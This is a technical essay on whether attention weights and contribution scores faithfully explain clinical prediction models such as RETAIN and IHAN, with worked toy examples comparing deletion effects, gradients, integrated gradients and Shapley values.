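BEHRT, a 2020 model for health records, is a transformer, so it mixes its inputs repeatedly. In each layer, a transformer replaces the vector at every position in the record with a new one computed from all the positions that it may attend to. If the layers only averaged, and the first layer gave each of two visits half of itself and half of the other, the two new vectors would be identical. The second layer could then put a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 on "visit 2", and the result would be the same even split between the original visits. Real transformers also add each position's old vector to the new one, which keeps the positions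 partly distinct, but the weights in later layers still refer to mixtures. A transformer with six layers and twelve parallel sets of weights in each also produces 72 tables of attention weights for a single record, and whoever designs the display has to select or average them.

In 2021, Jin and colleagues asked for more studies to separate what transformer self-attention puts into a vector from the contribution of the context, and cautioned against reading attention directly as contribution in medicine. *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (2024) still groups transformers such as HiTANet and LSAN with the recurrent models as methods that use attention weights to explain how important codes and visits are. LSAN has one set of weights for the codes and another for the visits. The survey's conclusion that these weights show which symptoms and visits "are paid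 more attention to" is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying they show importance.

The stronger reading still appears in newer work, including Yang and Liu's 2026 review of oncology models and the study of HIV care in Tanzania. The Tanzania study uses language models that mix their inputs in this way.

### A hierarchical model with its recurrent network off the path

A model can contain a recurrent network and still belong to a different class from Dipole. *Interpretable Hierarchical Attention Network for Medical Condition Identification* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes IHAN, which predicts stage 3 chronic kidney disease from three years of insurance claims, laboratory results and medical records. IHAN has attention weights at three levels: codes within a visit, visits, and four types of code (diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests and drugs).

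For one type of code, the calculation runs as follows. Each code $k$ at visit $j$ has an embedding $\mathbf{e}_{jk}$, and softmax gives it a code weight $\alpha^{(c)}_{jk}$. The visit vector is the weighted average $\mathbf{v}_j = \sum_k \alpha^{(c)}_{jk}\mathbf{e}_{jk}$. A recurrent network processes the visit vectors and produces states $\mathbf{h}_j$, from which a second softmax computes the visit weights $\alpha^{(v)}_j$. The patient's vector is then

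$$\mathbf{m} = \sum_j \alpha^{(v)}_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

and the logit is $W\mathbf{m} + b$. The sum uses the visit vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$, not the states $\mathbf{h}_j$. The recurrent network therefore affects only the weights, as in RETAIN, and substituting the definitions gives an exact score for each code:

$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha^{(v)}_j\,\alpha^{(c)}_{jk}\,W\mathbf{e}_{jk}$$

When there are several types of code, each score is also multiplied by the weight of its type. In both versions, the scores and the bias add up to the logit, so the formula that Fang and colleagues publish is correct. It would have been wrong if they had summed the states instead.

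Fang and colleagues point out that RETAIN weights the coordinates of the embedding and has no attention on individual codes. Their model, IHAN, adds code weights but drops the coordinate weights, so $W\mathbf{e}_{jk}$ is the same number wherever the code occurs. Since all the attention weights are positive, a code's score has the same sign in every patient, a consequence they don't discuss. Unlike RETAIN, IHAN can't give a diuretic a positive score after kidney disease and a negative one otherwise. In effect, it learns one fixed number per code, and the logit is the bias plus a weighted average of the numbers for the codes in the record.

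The ratio between two codes of the same type at the same visit is fixed too, because each code's raw attention score depends only on its own embedding. The figures for the example patient fit this. At four visits in 2019, the patient had both a high creatinine result and a low filtration rate, two signs of poor kidney function:

| Date | High creatinine | Low filtration rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
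| February 18 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 1.25 |
| June 10 | 0.099 | 0.079 | 1.25 |
| September 15 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 1.25 |
| December 29 | 0.330 | 0.264 | 1.25 |

Fang and colleagues observe that the more recent abnormal results contributed more. The pattern is real, but the fixed ratio shows that it comes from changes in the visit weights or in the number and kind of other laboratory codes at the visit, not from a fresh assessment of each test. Because a visit's code weights sum to 1, adding an unrelated test on the same day shrinks the creatinine score even if the creatinine result stays the same.

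The model gave this patient a risk of 0.414, which is a logit of −0.35. Fang and colleagues print scores for only 14 of the 306 codes in the record, those larger than 0.01 in either direction, and these add up to about 0.03. The bias and the other 292 codes must account for the remaining −0.37 or so. A doctor who sees only the 14 scores can't check the sum or tell how much of the prediction comes from the bias.

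Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, has negative scores, and Fang and colleagues conclude that proper medication reduced the risk of kidney disease. The scores show only that the model assigns a negative number to that drug code in every patient.

The code with the highest mean score across patients is a diagnosis of stage 3 chronic kidney disease, the condition the model is supposed to predict. It scores 1.289, and the next code scores 0.324. Fang and colleagues remark that such patients are easy to predict. I think this ranking is the most useful result in their tables, because a buyer can see from it that much of the model's AUROC of about 0.91 may come from recognizing people who already have the disease.

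### Attention on features, with a network after it

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, apply attention without any sequence of visits. They describe each of 736 heart failure patients at a Chinese hospital with 105 features, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs, and predict readmission within a year. One layer computes a weight for every feature, and the model multiplies each feature by its weight:

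$$\boldsymbol\alpha = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{g} = \boldsymbol\alpha \odot \mathbf{x}$$

An ordinary neural network with a hidden layer then computes the prediction from $\mathbf{g}$. Unlike in Dipole, the inputs are not mixed before the attention step. But the hidden layer can ignore a feature with a large attention weight, reverse its effect or combine it with others, and the weight does not reflect any of this. A feature with the value 0 also stays at 0 whatever its weight.

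Chen and colleagues nevertheless call a feature's attention weight its contribution, and Wang and Zhu repeat this interpretation in their survey. For one patient, the two largest weights were 0.114 for NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and 0.035 for sodium, compared with 0.0095 if all features were weighted equally. NT-proBNP's weight was among the ten highest for each of the 736 patients, which makes medical sense. But the constant $\mathbf{b}$ in the formula can give a feature a high weight for every patient, regardless of their values.

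Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are all positive and so can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. This weakens one of their examples, in which calcium channel blockers rank high for a patient who takes them. They say this ranking agrees with a guideline warning that these drugs may harm some heart failure patients, but the weight would be equally high if the drug lowered the predicted risk.

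The gain in accuracy is also doubtful. The model's AUROC was 0.691, compared with 0.684 for logistic regression, with standard deviations of about 0.04. Chen and colleagues report a significant difference, but their test compared the two models' predicted labels, so it shows that the models classify patients differently, not that one classifies better. Logistic regression gives each feature a signed contribution, and these contributions add up to the logit. Its explanation is therefore clearer than the attention model's, which was little or no more accurate on these data.

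Attention weights can be negative. *MGP-AttTCN* (2019) describes a sepsis model with positive and negative weights for each variable at each time. A positive weight means that the variable raises the predicted probability, which removes the ambiguity about direction. As support for the weights, the paper reports that a clinician found them plausible for one patient.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU* (2019) describes models that use attention to average the embeddings of a patient's codes, then pass the average through fully connected layers to get a score. To explain the model, the researchers handle these later layers differently, passing one code's embedding at a time through them and recording the result. They also sample the network weights to estimate a range of uncertainty for the weights and risk scores, much as INPREM samples its gates.

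Scoring each code by how the layers respond to it alone gives that code the same score for every patient. If the layers were linear, the score of an average would equal the average of the scores, and the single-code results would hold for real records. They may not hold when the layers are non-linear. For example, a drug that scores low alone may matter a great deal alongside a particular diagnosis.

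### What each model's scores require

The table compares the scores as their designers present them. "Fixed weights" stands for the fixed-weight assumption.

| Model | What has a score | Do the scores add up to the logit? | Do they have a sign? | What must hold for a score to mean importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | Each code at each visit | Yes, with the bias | Yes | Fixed weights |
| RetainEX | Each code at each visit; visits by summing | Yes, with no constant | Yes | Fixed weights; an empty record at a risk of 0.5 is a sensible reference |
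| INPREM | Each code at each visit, for each class | Yes for codes present, apart from any constant | Yes, within a class | Fixed weights; the reader compares the classes |
| IHAN | Each code at each visit | Yes, with the bias | Yes, the same in every patient | Fixed weights for codes, visits and types |
| Dipole | Each visit, through its state | No, the weights sum to 1 | No | Each state reflects mainly its own visit, and the output uses all states alike |
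| BEHRT and similar transformers | Each position, in each layer | No | No | The layers leave positions largely unmixed, and the chosen layer is the relevant one |
| Chen and colleagues' readmission model | Each patient feature | No, the weights sum to 1 | No | The hidden layer uses all weighted features alike |
| ICU readmission models | Each code, once for all patients | Not in general | Yes, given the weight in the final layer | A code acts in a full record as it does alone |

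## Why can scores that add up to the prediction still misdescribe the model?

RETAIN's contribution scores add up to the logit by construction, so adding them up doesn't test whether they describe the model well. Choi and colleagues interpret the scores by holding the attention weights $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ "fixed as the attention of doctors" and asking which code would then change the prediction most. But removing a code changes the input to both recurrent networks, which then compute new weights for the remaining codes, and the scores don't account for this change.

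### Coefficients that depend on the whole record

Let $i$ stand for one code at one visit, with $x_i = 1$ if the code is present and 0 otherwise. RETAIN's logit has the form

$$z(x) = b + \sum_i c_i(x)\,x_i$$

The coefficient $c_i(x)$ is $\alpha_j W(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k])$ for code $k$ at visit $j$, and the contribution score is $\omega_i = c_i(x)\,x_i$. Unlike the coefficients of a logistic regression, $c_i$ depends on the record $x$.

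Now delete code $i$, which is present, and call the shorter record $x^{-i}$. Its logit is $b + \sum_{m \neq i} c_m(x^{-i})\,x_m$. Subtracting this from $z(x)$ gives the deletion effect:

$$z(x) - z(x^{-i}) = \omega_i + \sum_{m \neq i}\big[c_m(x) - c_m(x^{-i})\big]\,x_m$$

Deleting a code changes the prediction by the code's own score plus the effect of any changes its removal causes in the other codes' coefficients. The fixed-weight assumption sets those coefficient changes to zero. They really are zero in a linear model, where the effect of leaving out an input equals the input times its weight, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

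The gradient has a matching formula, which follows from the product rule:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = c_i(x) + \sum_m x_m\,\frac{\partial c_m}{\partial x_i}$$

This sum includes $m = i$, because a code's coefficient can depend on its own entry.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) studied models of this form in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They conclude that such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network if its coefficients are unrestricted. The coefficients act like those of a linear model only if they change little between similar inputs, so that they nearly equal the gradient. The sum in the gradient formula measures the difference between the coefficients and the gradient.

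Nothing in RETAIN's training requires the coefficients to change slowly as the inputs change. Choi and colleagues did penalize large weights, which tends to make a network's output smoother, but they exempted the two recurrent networks that determine how quickly the coefficients change. Later papers are less careful about this condition. Kwon and colleagues write that each input has a "linear relationship" with the final score in RetainEX, and *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* justifies the same formula by RETAIN's "almost-linear structure". Both descriptions are true only while the attention weights stay fixed.

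### Deleting code C from the toy patient

The toy patient from the account of RETAIN has code A at visit 1, with a contribution score of 1, and code C at visit 2, with a contribution score of 0. If we delete C but keep visit 2 as an empty visit and rerun the model, the raw attention score of visit 2 falls from 1.10 to 0. Visit 1 also has a raw score of 0, so softmax gives the two visits equal weights.

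| | Full record | Without C | Without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit weights | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Score of A | 1 | 2 | – |
| Score of C | 0 | – | 0 |
| Logit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

C has a deletion effect of 1 − 2 = −1. C's own score reflects none of this effect, which comes entirely from A's coefficient rising from 1 to 2 when C is removed. Code C therefore lowers the patient's predicted risk from 0.88 to 0.73, but a doctor reading the scores would conclude that it does nothing. The scores add up exactly in every column, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. For A, the score of 1 happens to equal the deletion effect.

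The gradient also reflects C's influence. If we let C's entry $s$ vary between 0 and 1, the logit is $4/(1+3^s)$, which has a slope of −0.82 at $s = 1$. This slope differs from the deletion effect of −1 because the logit does not fall in a straight line as $s$ increases.

Deleting visit 2 altogether has a larger effect, because visit 1 then gets all the weight. The logit rises from 1 to 4, a probability of 0.98. Deleting visit 1 instead lowers the logit from 1 to 0. By this measure visit 2 matters three times as much as visit 1, which is the ratio of their visit weights, although its contribution score is 0. In this example, the visit weights rank the two visits correctly by the size of their deletion effects, although they seemed the worse guide to each visit's share of the logit. They can't show that visit 2 lowers the risk.

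### The two medications in RETAIN's figure

RETAIN's published example contains the same effect. In the third version of their figure, Choi and colleagues added medications to the record of the patient who developed heart failure. From day 219 onward, the record includes antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, both treatments for the patient's irregular heartbeat. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, a fall of 0.17 in the logit.

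The medications had negative scores, especially toward the end of the record. Choi and colleagues also report that adding them reduced the positive scores of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. Those two codes were still in the record with the same embeddings, so the reduction must have come from changes in their attention weights, which the interpretation holds fixed.

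The fall of 0.17 combines the medications' own scores with the changes in the scores of all the other codes. Choi and colleagues plot the scores without stating their values, so a reader can't work out how much each part contributed. A clinician who looked only at the bars for the medications would miss the medications' influence on the heart codes.

From this run, Choi and colleagues infer that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure. The run doesn't support that, because it only changed the patient's record. At most it shows that the model predicts a lower risk when the record contains these drug codes. This could be, for example, because patients who receive the drugs see a cardiologist more often or have milder disease than others with the same diagnoses. Matching controls to cases by sex, age and location does not remove such differences.

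The lower risk may not be specific to these drugs. Any code added to the later visits could shift the attention weights and shrink the scores of the heart codes. Adding an unrelated code, such as one for a skin cream, at the same visits would have tested this. If the risk had fallen by a similar amount, the figure would be evidence about RETAIN's attention, not about heart medication.

### Visits compete for weight

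The toy patient's risk changed through softmax. To see when competition between visits raises a prediction and when it lowers it, let $u_j = W(\boldsymbol\beta_j \odot \mathbf{v}_j)$ be the amount that visit $j$ would contribute if its weight were 1. If the raw score $e_j$ increases slightly and the coordinate weights stay the same, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_m \alpha_m u_m$$

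Extra weight on a visit raises the logit only if the visit's content is above the weighted average for the record. In the toy patient, $u_1 = 4$, $u_2 = 0$ and the weighted average is 1, so the logit changes at a rate of 0.75 × (0 − 1) = −0.75 with respect to visit 2's raw score. That raw score changes by ln 3 per unit of C's entry, so the slope with respect to C's entry is −0.75 × ln 3 ≈ −0.82, as before.

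A vaccination code can change a patient's predicted risk even if its contribution score is always 0. The new visit takes attention weight from the rest of the record, which lowers the predicted risk if the other scores add up to a positive number and raises it if they add up to a negative number.

Training can make this effect small by giving routine visits very low raw scores, but softmax never gives a visit a weight of exactly zero. You and colleagues describe a related problem in which softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the attention is a default that no input caused. Choi and colleagues mention sparsemax, which can replace softmax and set some weights to zero. Visits with zero weight would no longer reduce the weights of the others, but the remaining visits would still affect each other's weights.

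In long records, where each visit has a small weight, competition produces smaller changes, but the contribution scores are smaller too. A code's score and the rate above are both proportional to $\alpha_j$, so the error from competition does not shrink relative to the score.

RETAIN reads the record in reverse, so codes at recent visits influence the coordinate weights of more visits than codes at old ones do. In Choi and colleagues' example, the highest scores belonged to heart codes at recent visits, where deleting a code can change the most coefficients. The glucose-forecasting version of RETAIN reads measurements in forward order because its designers found no benefit from reversing them. In that version, deleting the oldest measurements can change the most coefficients.

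### One set of predictions, several sets of scores

It is also hard to tell which part of the calculation makes a code important, because a visit's large share of the logit can come from its visit weight, its coordinate weights or the embeddings of its codes. A large visit weight or embedding does not measure importance by itself, since either can change without affecting any prediction or contribution score if other parts of the model compensate. As the account of RETAIN explained, rescaling $\boldsymbol\beta$ can offset a change in $\alpha$. Similarly, halving one entry of $W$ offsets doubling the matching coordinate of every embedding, provided that the recurrent networks adjust to the new scale.

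Measurements on language models support using more than the attention weight to rank tokens (words or pieces of words). *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares four ways of ranking the tokens in math problems by removing the top-ranked ones and recording how much worse the model predicts the text. The best method combines the attention weight with the length and direction of each token's vector. It did better than raw attention weights for every model, dataset and number of removed tokens tested.

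RETAIN's contribution score does combine all three parts, so it avoids these ambiguities. But another remains, because two networks can make the same predictions and still have different contribution scores. Suppose the logit is 2 if a visit contains both kidney disease and a diuretic, and 0 otherwise. In one network, the kidney disease embedding supplies the 2, and the diuretic only switches on the coordinate weight that lets it through. In the other, the diuretic's embedding supplies the 2, and kidney disease is the switch. For a patient with this one visit, the scores are:

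| | Kidney disease | Diuretic |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the first network | 2 | 0 |
| Score in the second network | 0 | 2 |
| Deletion effect in either network | 2 | 2 |

The two networks make the same prediction for every combination of these codes, but a doctor reading the scores would attribute that prediction to the disease in one network and to the drug in the other.

You et al. found the same fault in layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output backward through its layers until every input has a share. One of its rules splits the credit for a product evenly between the two factors. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, but 12, 6 and 6 if it first multiplies 3 by 4. In either order, setting any input to zero removes the full 24. They also built two small attention networks that performed their operations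 in different orders but produced identical outputs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

A clinician wants to know how the prediction depends on the patient's codes, and that dependence is the same in both networks. A defender of contribution scores could reply that the networks differ inside and that the scores correctly reflect the difference. This is a fair answer to an engineer who studies how a network's parts fit together, but it doesn't address the clinician's question.

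### Absent codes as the reference

Every absent code has a score of 0, including the two medications before Choi and colleagues added them. Adding them lowered the logit by 0.17, so a doctor can't tell from an absent code's score how the prediction would change if the code appeared.

Absence is the reference because of how the designers encoded the record. In a logistic regression with the logit $-1 + 2x$, where $x = 1$ means diabetes, a patient without diabetes has a logit of −1, and this entry contributes 0. We could instead record $x' = 1$ for "no diabetes" and write the same model as $1 - 2x'$. The same patient still has a logit of −1, but the entry now contributes −2. Measurements have this problem too. In the glucose-forecasting model, the reference for a raw reading is an impossible glucose level of 0. If the designers first subtract the average reading, the reference becomes an average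 reading, and every contribution changes.

Taken together, RETAIN's scores reflect a comparison between the patient's record and an empty one, and anyone can run the model on both. A single code's score doesn't correspond to such a comparison, because it combines attention weights computed with the code present and a final sum that leaves the code out. The model never does this calculation for any patient.

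Other methods at least make their reference explicit. Du and colleagues explained their transformer with integrated gradients, which divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the prediction for a chosen baseline input among the inputs. They describe the usual baseline as an "uninformative" input, such as a vector of zeros. Because researchers have to choose the baseline, readers can dispute the choice. Deletion tests of explanations involve a similar choice, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods in these tests depends heavily on what researchers substitute for the deleted inputs.

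### Adding the same amount to every class

Contribution scores are also ambiguous in models with several classes, such as INPREM. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the class logits, so adding the same vector to the output weights of every class changes the contribution scores but not the predictions. Each code's score shifts by the same amount for every class, though that amount can differ between codes.

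Suppose a model chooses between heart failure, stroke and neither, and a code has the scores 1, 0.5 and 2. A different set of output weights could give the code scores of −1, −1.5 and 0 and still produce the same probabilities for every patient. Based on its heart failure score, the code would look like a risk factor in the first version and protective in the second. RETAIN's heart failure model avoids this problem because it has a single logit.

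Differences between class scores don't have this ambiguity. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) score contributions to the difference between two logits, one for a singular verb and one for a plural verb, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. For the invented code, heart failure minus neither is −1 and heart failure minus stroke is +0.5 in both versions. The code is therefore evidence for heart failure when the alternative is stroke, but evidence against it when the alternative is neither condition, so a display has to name the alternative.

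*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) compares a class with all the others instead of with a single alternative. For images, it starts from the gradient of the class's probability, which weights the other classes by their own probabilities. The same idea applied to contribution scores would give a code the value $p_t\,(s_t - \sum_n p_n s_n)$ for class $t$, where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of class $n$ and $s_n$ is the code's score for that class. Adding the same amount to every $s_n$ doesn't change this value.

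A penalty on large output weights during training pushes the model toward the version whose weights average to zero across the classes. This makes the scores less arbitrary, but a reader would need to know that the designers used such a penalty.

### What the scores get right

Contribution scores describe RETAIN's last step exactly. Given the attention weights the model computed for the patient, they give the correct size and sign of every term in the final sum. This is enough to catch some serious faults, such as a large term for a code that records the disease the model should predict.

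There is also a good argument for holding the weights fixed. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) points out that an input to an attention step affects the output both directly and through the weights. Multiplying each input by its full gradient counts both effects, but the results no longer add up to the output. In the toy patient, they are 1 for A and −0.82 for C, which add up to 0.18, while the logit is 1. For a transformer that classified images of digits, the paper reports that these totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have equaled.

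Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the gradient. In RETAIN, treating both $\alpha$ and $\boldsymbol\beta$ as constants gives exactly the contribution score. Ali and colleagues tested the remedy on nine datasets of text, images and molecules by starting with an empty input and adding the highest-scoring parts first. If the scores are good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly. Treating the attention weights as constants improved the result on six datasets, made no difference on one and made it slightly worse on two. The gains were small, at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the transformer's normalization layers as constant helped on all nine datasets, by up to 0.083, but RETAIN has no such layers.

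You and colleagues compared scores directly with deletion effects in BERT, a transformer for text. The correlations were averages over texts from two collections of movie reviews:

| Method | SST (short texts) | IMDB (long texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Credit also passed back through softmax | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Holding the weights constant was the best of these approximations, but a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and even 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the deletion effects unexplained. RETAIN's scores may match deletion effects better than this because it has one weighted sum, whereas BERT has twelve layers of attention. However, RETAIN's recurrent networks could also make the match worse.

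The advantage of treating attention weights as constants also varies between models. Arras and colleagues counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject of the verb that a language model had to predict. With constant attention weights, the rate was 74% of sentences for GPT2-small and 69% for Llama-3.2-1B. With a method that also gave credit to the attention weights, the rates were 71% and 88%. Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the model families differ. They assume that a model ought to use the subject, so their test is weaker evidence about faithfulness than a deletion test.

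Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the prediction, so many different sets of scores can satisfy it. It is a single equation, while a patient with 165 code entries has 165 scores. Dividing the logit minus the bias equally among the entries would satisfy it without showing which ones influenced the prediction. *HiLRP* (2026), a study of image transformers, found a conflict between completeness and locating the relevant part of the image. Treating attention weights as constants preserved 0.82 of the total to be divided, while passing credit through softmax preserved 0.29 but located the relevant part better on one of the models.

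According to the deletion formula, a code's contribution score is a good approximation of the effect of deleting it only if the resulting changes in the other coefficients add up to a small amount compared with the score. This condition can fail even when each change is tiny. If deleting one code lowered each of 164 other coefficients by just 0.005, the changes would add up to 0.82, almost five times the effect of the two medications in RETAIN's figure. Changes in opposite directions may cancel, but the architecture does not guarantee it. One could train a model to keep its coefficients stable, or use Shapley values, which average a code's effect over many combinations of the other codes. For an existing model, the sensible first step is to measure how much the contribution scores differ from the deletion effects.

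### Measuring the gap on a trained model

Researchers can compute the contribution score and the deletion effect of every code present in each test patient's record. The gap is the effect minus the score, and the deletion formula implies that it equals the combined change in the other codes' terms. Researchers should state whether a visit that loses its only code stays in the record, because this determines whether the effect in the toy patient is −1 or −3.

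Researchers often avoid measuring deletion effects because of the computation required. According to You and colleagues, modern networks make it impractical, and Du and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because deletion takes more computation as the record gets longer. RETAIN is much smaller, and Choi and colleagues report that it made predictions for the entire heart failure test set in 0.63 seconds. At about 165 code entries per patient, deleting each one in turn would have taken around two minutes for the whole test set on their 2016 hardware.

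The rerun must recompute the attention weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test their own models by setting a feature's coefficient to zero, which they consider more reliable than removing the feature from the input. That test would be useless here because it leaves all the other coefficients unchanged, so the logit falls by exactly the feature's score, however strongly the feature influences the rest of the model.

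A correlation between scores and deletion effects is useful but ignores scale. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 10, 20 and 30. It also helps to report, separately for recent and old visits, how often scores and effects have opposite signs and how large the typical gap between them is relative to the typical score. Rerunning the model on the shortened record with the original visit weights shows how much of the gap comes from competition between visits. In the toy patient, the logit stays at 1 in that run, so competition accounts for all of the gap.

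Tests that compare only groups of inputs can miss these errors. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) describes a deletion test of a clinical attention model on kidney disease records and MIMIC-IV. Masking the features with the highest scores changed the predictions four to five times as much as masking those with the lowest. This is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the model. But the test used the absolute size of the changes, so it would not detect a feature that has a positive score but lowers the predicted risk.

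Two gradient calculations per patient are enough, one with the attention weights free to change and one with them held constant. The difference between the two gradients is the sum in the gradient formula. This is faster than deleting each code, but gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and a code is either present or absent.

Deletion can also mislead because the shortened input may look unlike anything in the training data, as You and colleagues acknowledge for their text experiments. In a health record, this alone may make the attention weights change sharply. Researchers can check this by repeating the comparison using only deletions that leave a combination of codes found in real patients. If the gap is still large, unusual records can't explain it.

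## Which other scores can be computed, and do they repair the fault?

In the toy patient, code C lowers the logit from 2 to 1, but its contribution score is 0 because the formula holds the visit weights fixed. Several general methods for explaining neural networks account for changes in these weights, and anyone can apply them to an existing model. Designers can also train the model so that its coefficients are constant or hardly change from record to record.

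### Gradient times input

In a linear model, an input's contribution is its coefficient times its value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network, which leads to the score

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

For a code that is present, $x_i = 1$, so the score is the slope. One gradient calculation gives the scores of all the codes and requires no reference record. For the toy patient, the scores are the 1 and −0.82 from before, which reflect C's influence but don't add up to the logit.

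*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which works with tables of clinical data, uses the absolute values of the slope and the input. In the toy patient this would give C a score of 0.82, which doesn't show that C lowers the risk. The paper also treats gradients as undefined for categorical inputs and uses a transformer's attention weights for those. That seems a poor choice, because any code with an embedding has a gradient, which, unlike an attention weight, can be negative.

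### Integrated gradients

A slope describes the model only at the patient's own record. Integrated gradients average the slope over a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the record $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The reference for the toy patient is the same two visits with no codes. Along the path from the reference to the patient, both codes have the same entry $t$, which rises from 0 to 1, and the logit is $4t/(1+3^t)$. The slope for A falls from 2 to 1 and averages 1.48, while the slope for C falls from 0 to −0.82 and averages −0.48. These averages are the two codes' scores, and they add up to 1, the difference between the patient's logit and the reference's. This property, called completeness, holds for every differentiable model.

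Software approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and recommends checking that the scores add up. With 20 steps, its formula gives the toy patient scores of 1.45 and −0.50, a total of 0.95. A translation model built on recurrent networks needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was so non-linear. RETAIN also uses recurrent networks, which is a reason to check its total carefully too.

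The reference is harder to choose. The same paper recommends an input that carries no signal and gives a near-zero prediction, such as all-zero embeddings for text. A health record also has dates. *BiPETE* (2025), a paper on a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders, keeps the embeddings for the visit and for how many days ago it took place in the reference. The scores then divide only the effect of the codes, and the timing gets no score. Keeping visit 2 in the toy patient's record as an empty visit is the same choice.

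Some clinical uses explain a different prediction from the one the patient received. *Improved Hierarchical Patient Classification with Language Model Pretraining over Clinical Notes* (2019) computes integrated gradients with a zero reference and 20 steps, but for clarity it runs a notes-only model on a single note selected from the patient's record. The scores can't show how that note interacted with the rest of the record.

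Medical codes cause another difficulty, because the path passes through records with fractional entries, such as half a diagnosis. Suppose the raw attention score of visit 2 grew with the square of C's entry instead of the entry itself. Every real record would get the same logit, since its entries are all 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change them. But the integrated gradients would change from 1.48 and −0.48 to 1.65 and −0.65, because they depend partly on how the network behaves for inputs that no patient can have.

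### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. They use only whole codes. Start from the reference, add the patient's codes one at a time in some order, and note how much the logit changes when code $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. With $M$ codes, and $z(S)$ for the logit of a record containing only the codes in the set $S$, the formula is

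$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[z(S \cup \{i\}) - z(S)\big]$$

For the toy patient, A and C can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the logit from 0 to 2, and C then lowers it to 1. If C comes first, it changes nothing, and A then raises the logit from 0 to 1. A's average contribution is 1.5 and C's is −0.5.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, missing inputs score 0, and the scores are consistent, meaning that an input's score never falls if a change to the model doesn't reduce that input's effect in any combination with the other inputs. RETAIN's contribution scores have the first two properties, so they must violate consistency. For example, in the two networks that predict from kidney disease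 and a diuretic, the diuretic has the same effect in both networks whatever else is in the record, but its contribution score is 0 in one and 2 in the other. Its Shapley value is 1 in both.

Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, averages the model's output over the inputs that are not yet known, so its reference is the average prediction rather than an empty record. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In the earlier diabetes example, with the logit $-1 + 2x$, suppose one patient in ten has diabetes. A patient without it gets a score of 2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2. The score is still −0.2 if "no diabetes" is recorded as the 1 instead, whereas with an empty reference it depended on the encoding. However, the scores now depend on which patients supply the average, and every code the patient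 lacks may also have a score.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes one run of the model for every subset of the codes. That is four runs for the toy patient but about $5 \times 10^{49}$ for a patient with 165 code entries. KernelSHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values by regression:

1. Choose subsets of the patient's codes and run the model on each.
2. Give a subset with $s$ of the $M$ codes the weight $\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$.
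3. Fit a linear model to the logits with these weights, requiring it to match the reference and the full record exactly. Its coefficients are the scores.

For the toy patient, the coefficients must add up to 1, with A's as close as possible to 2 and C's as close as possible to 0. The best fit is 1.5 for A and −0.5 for C, which are the exact Shapley values. In larger records, the estimate improves as more subsets are used. The formula concentrates the weight on subsets with almost none or almost all of the codes. With 165 codes, the one-code subsets have about 40 times the total weight of the 82-code subsets.

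Treating each visit as a unit makes the exact calculation possible for short records, because a record of ten visits requires 1,024 runs. But the result no longer separates the codes within a visit.

### Why the methods disagree on the toy patient

| Method | Code A | Code C | Total | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's contribution score | 1 | 0 | 1 | The code's term in the final sum |
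| Deletion effect | 1 | −1 | 0 | The change if this code alone were missing |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −0.82 | 0.18 | The slope at the patient's record |
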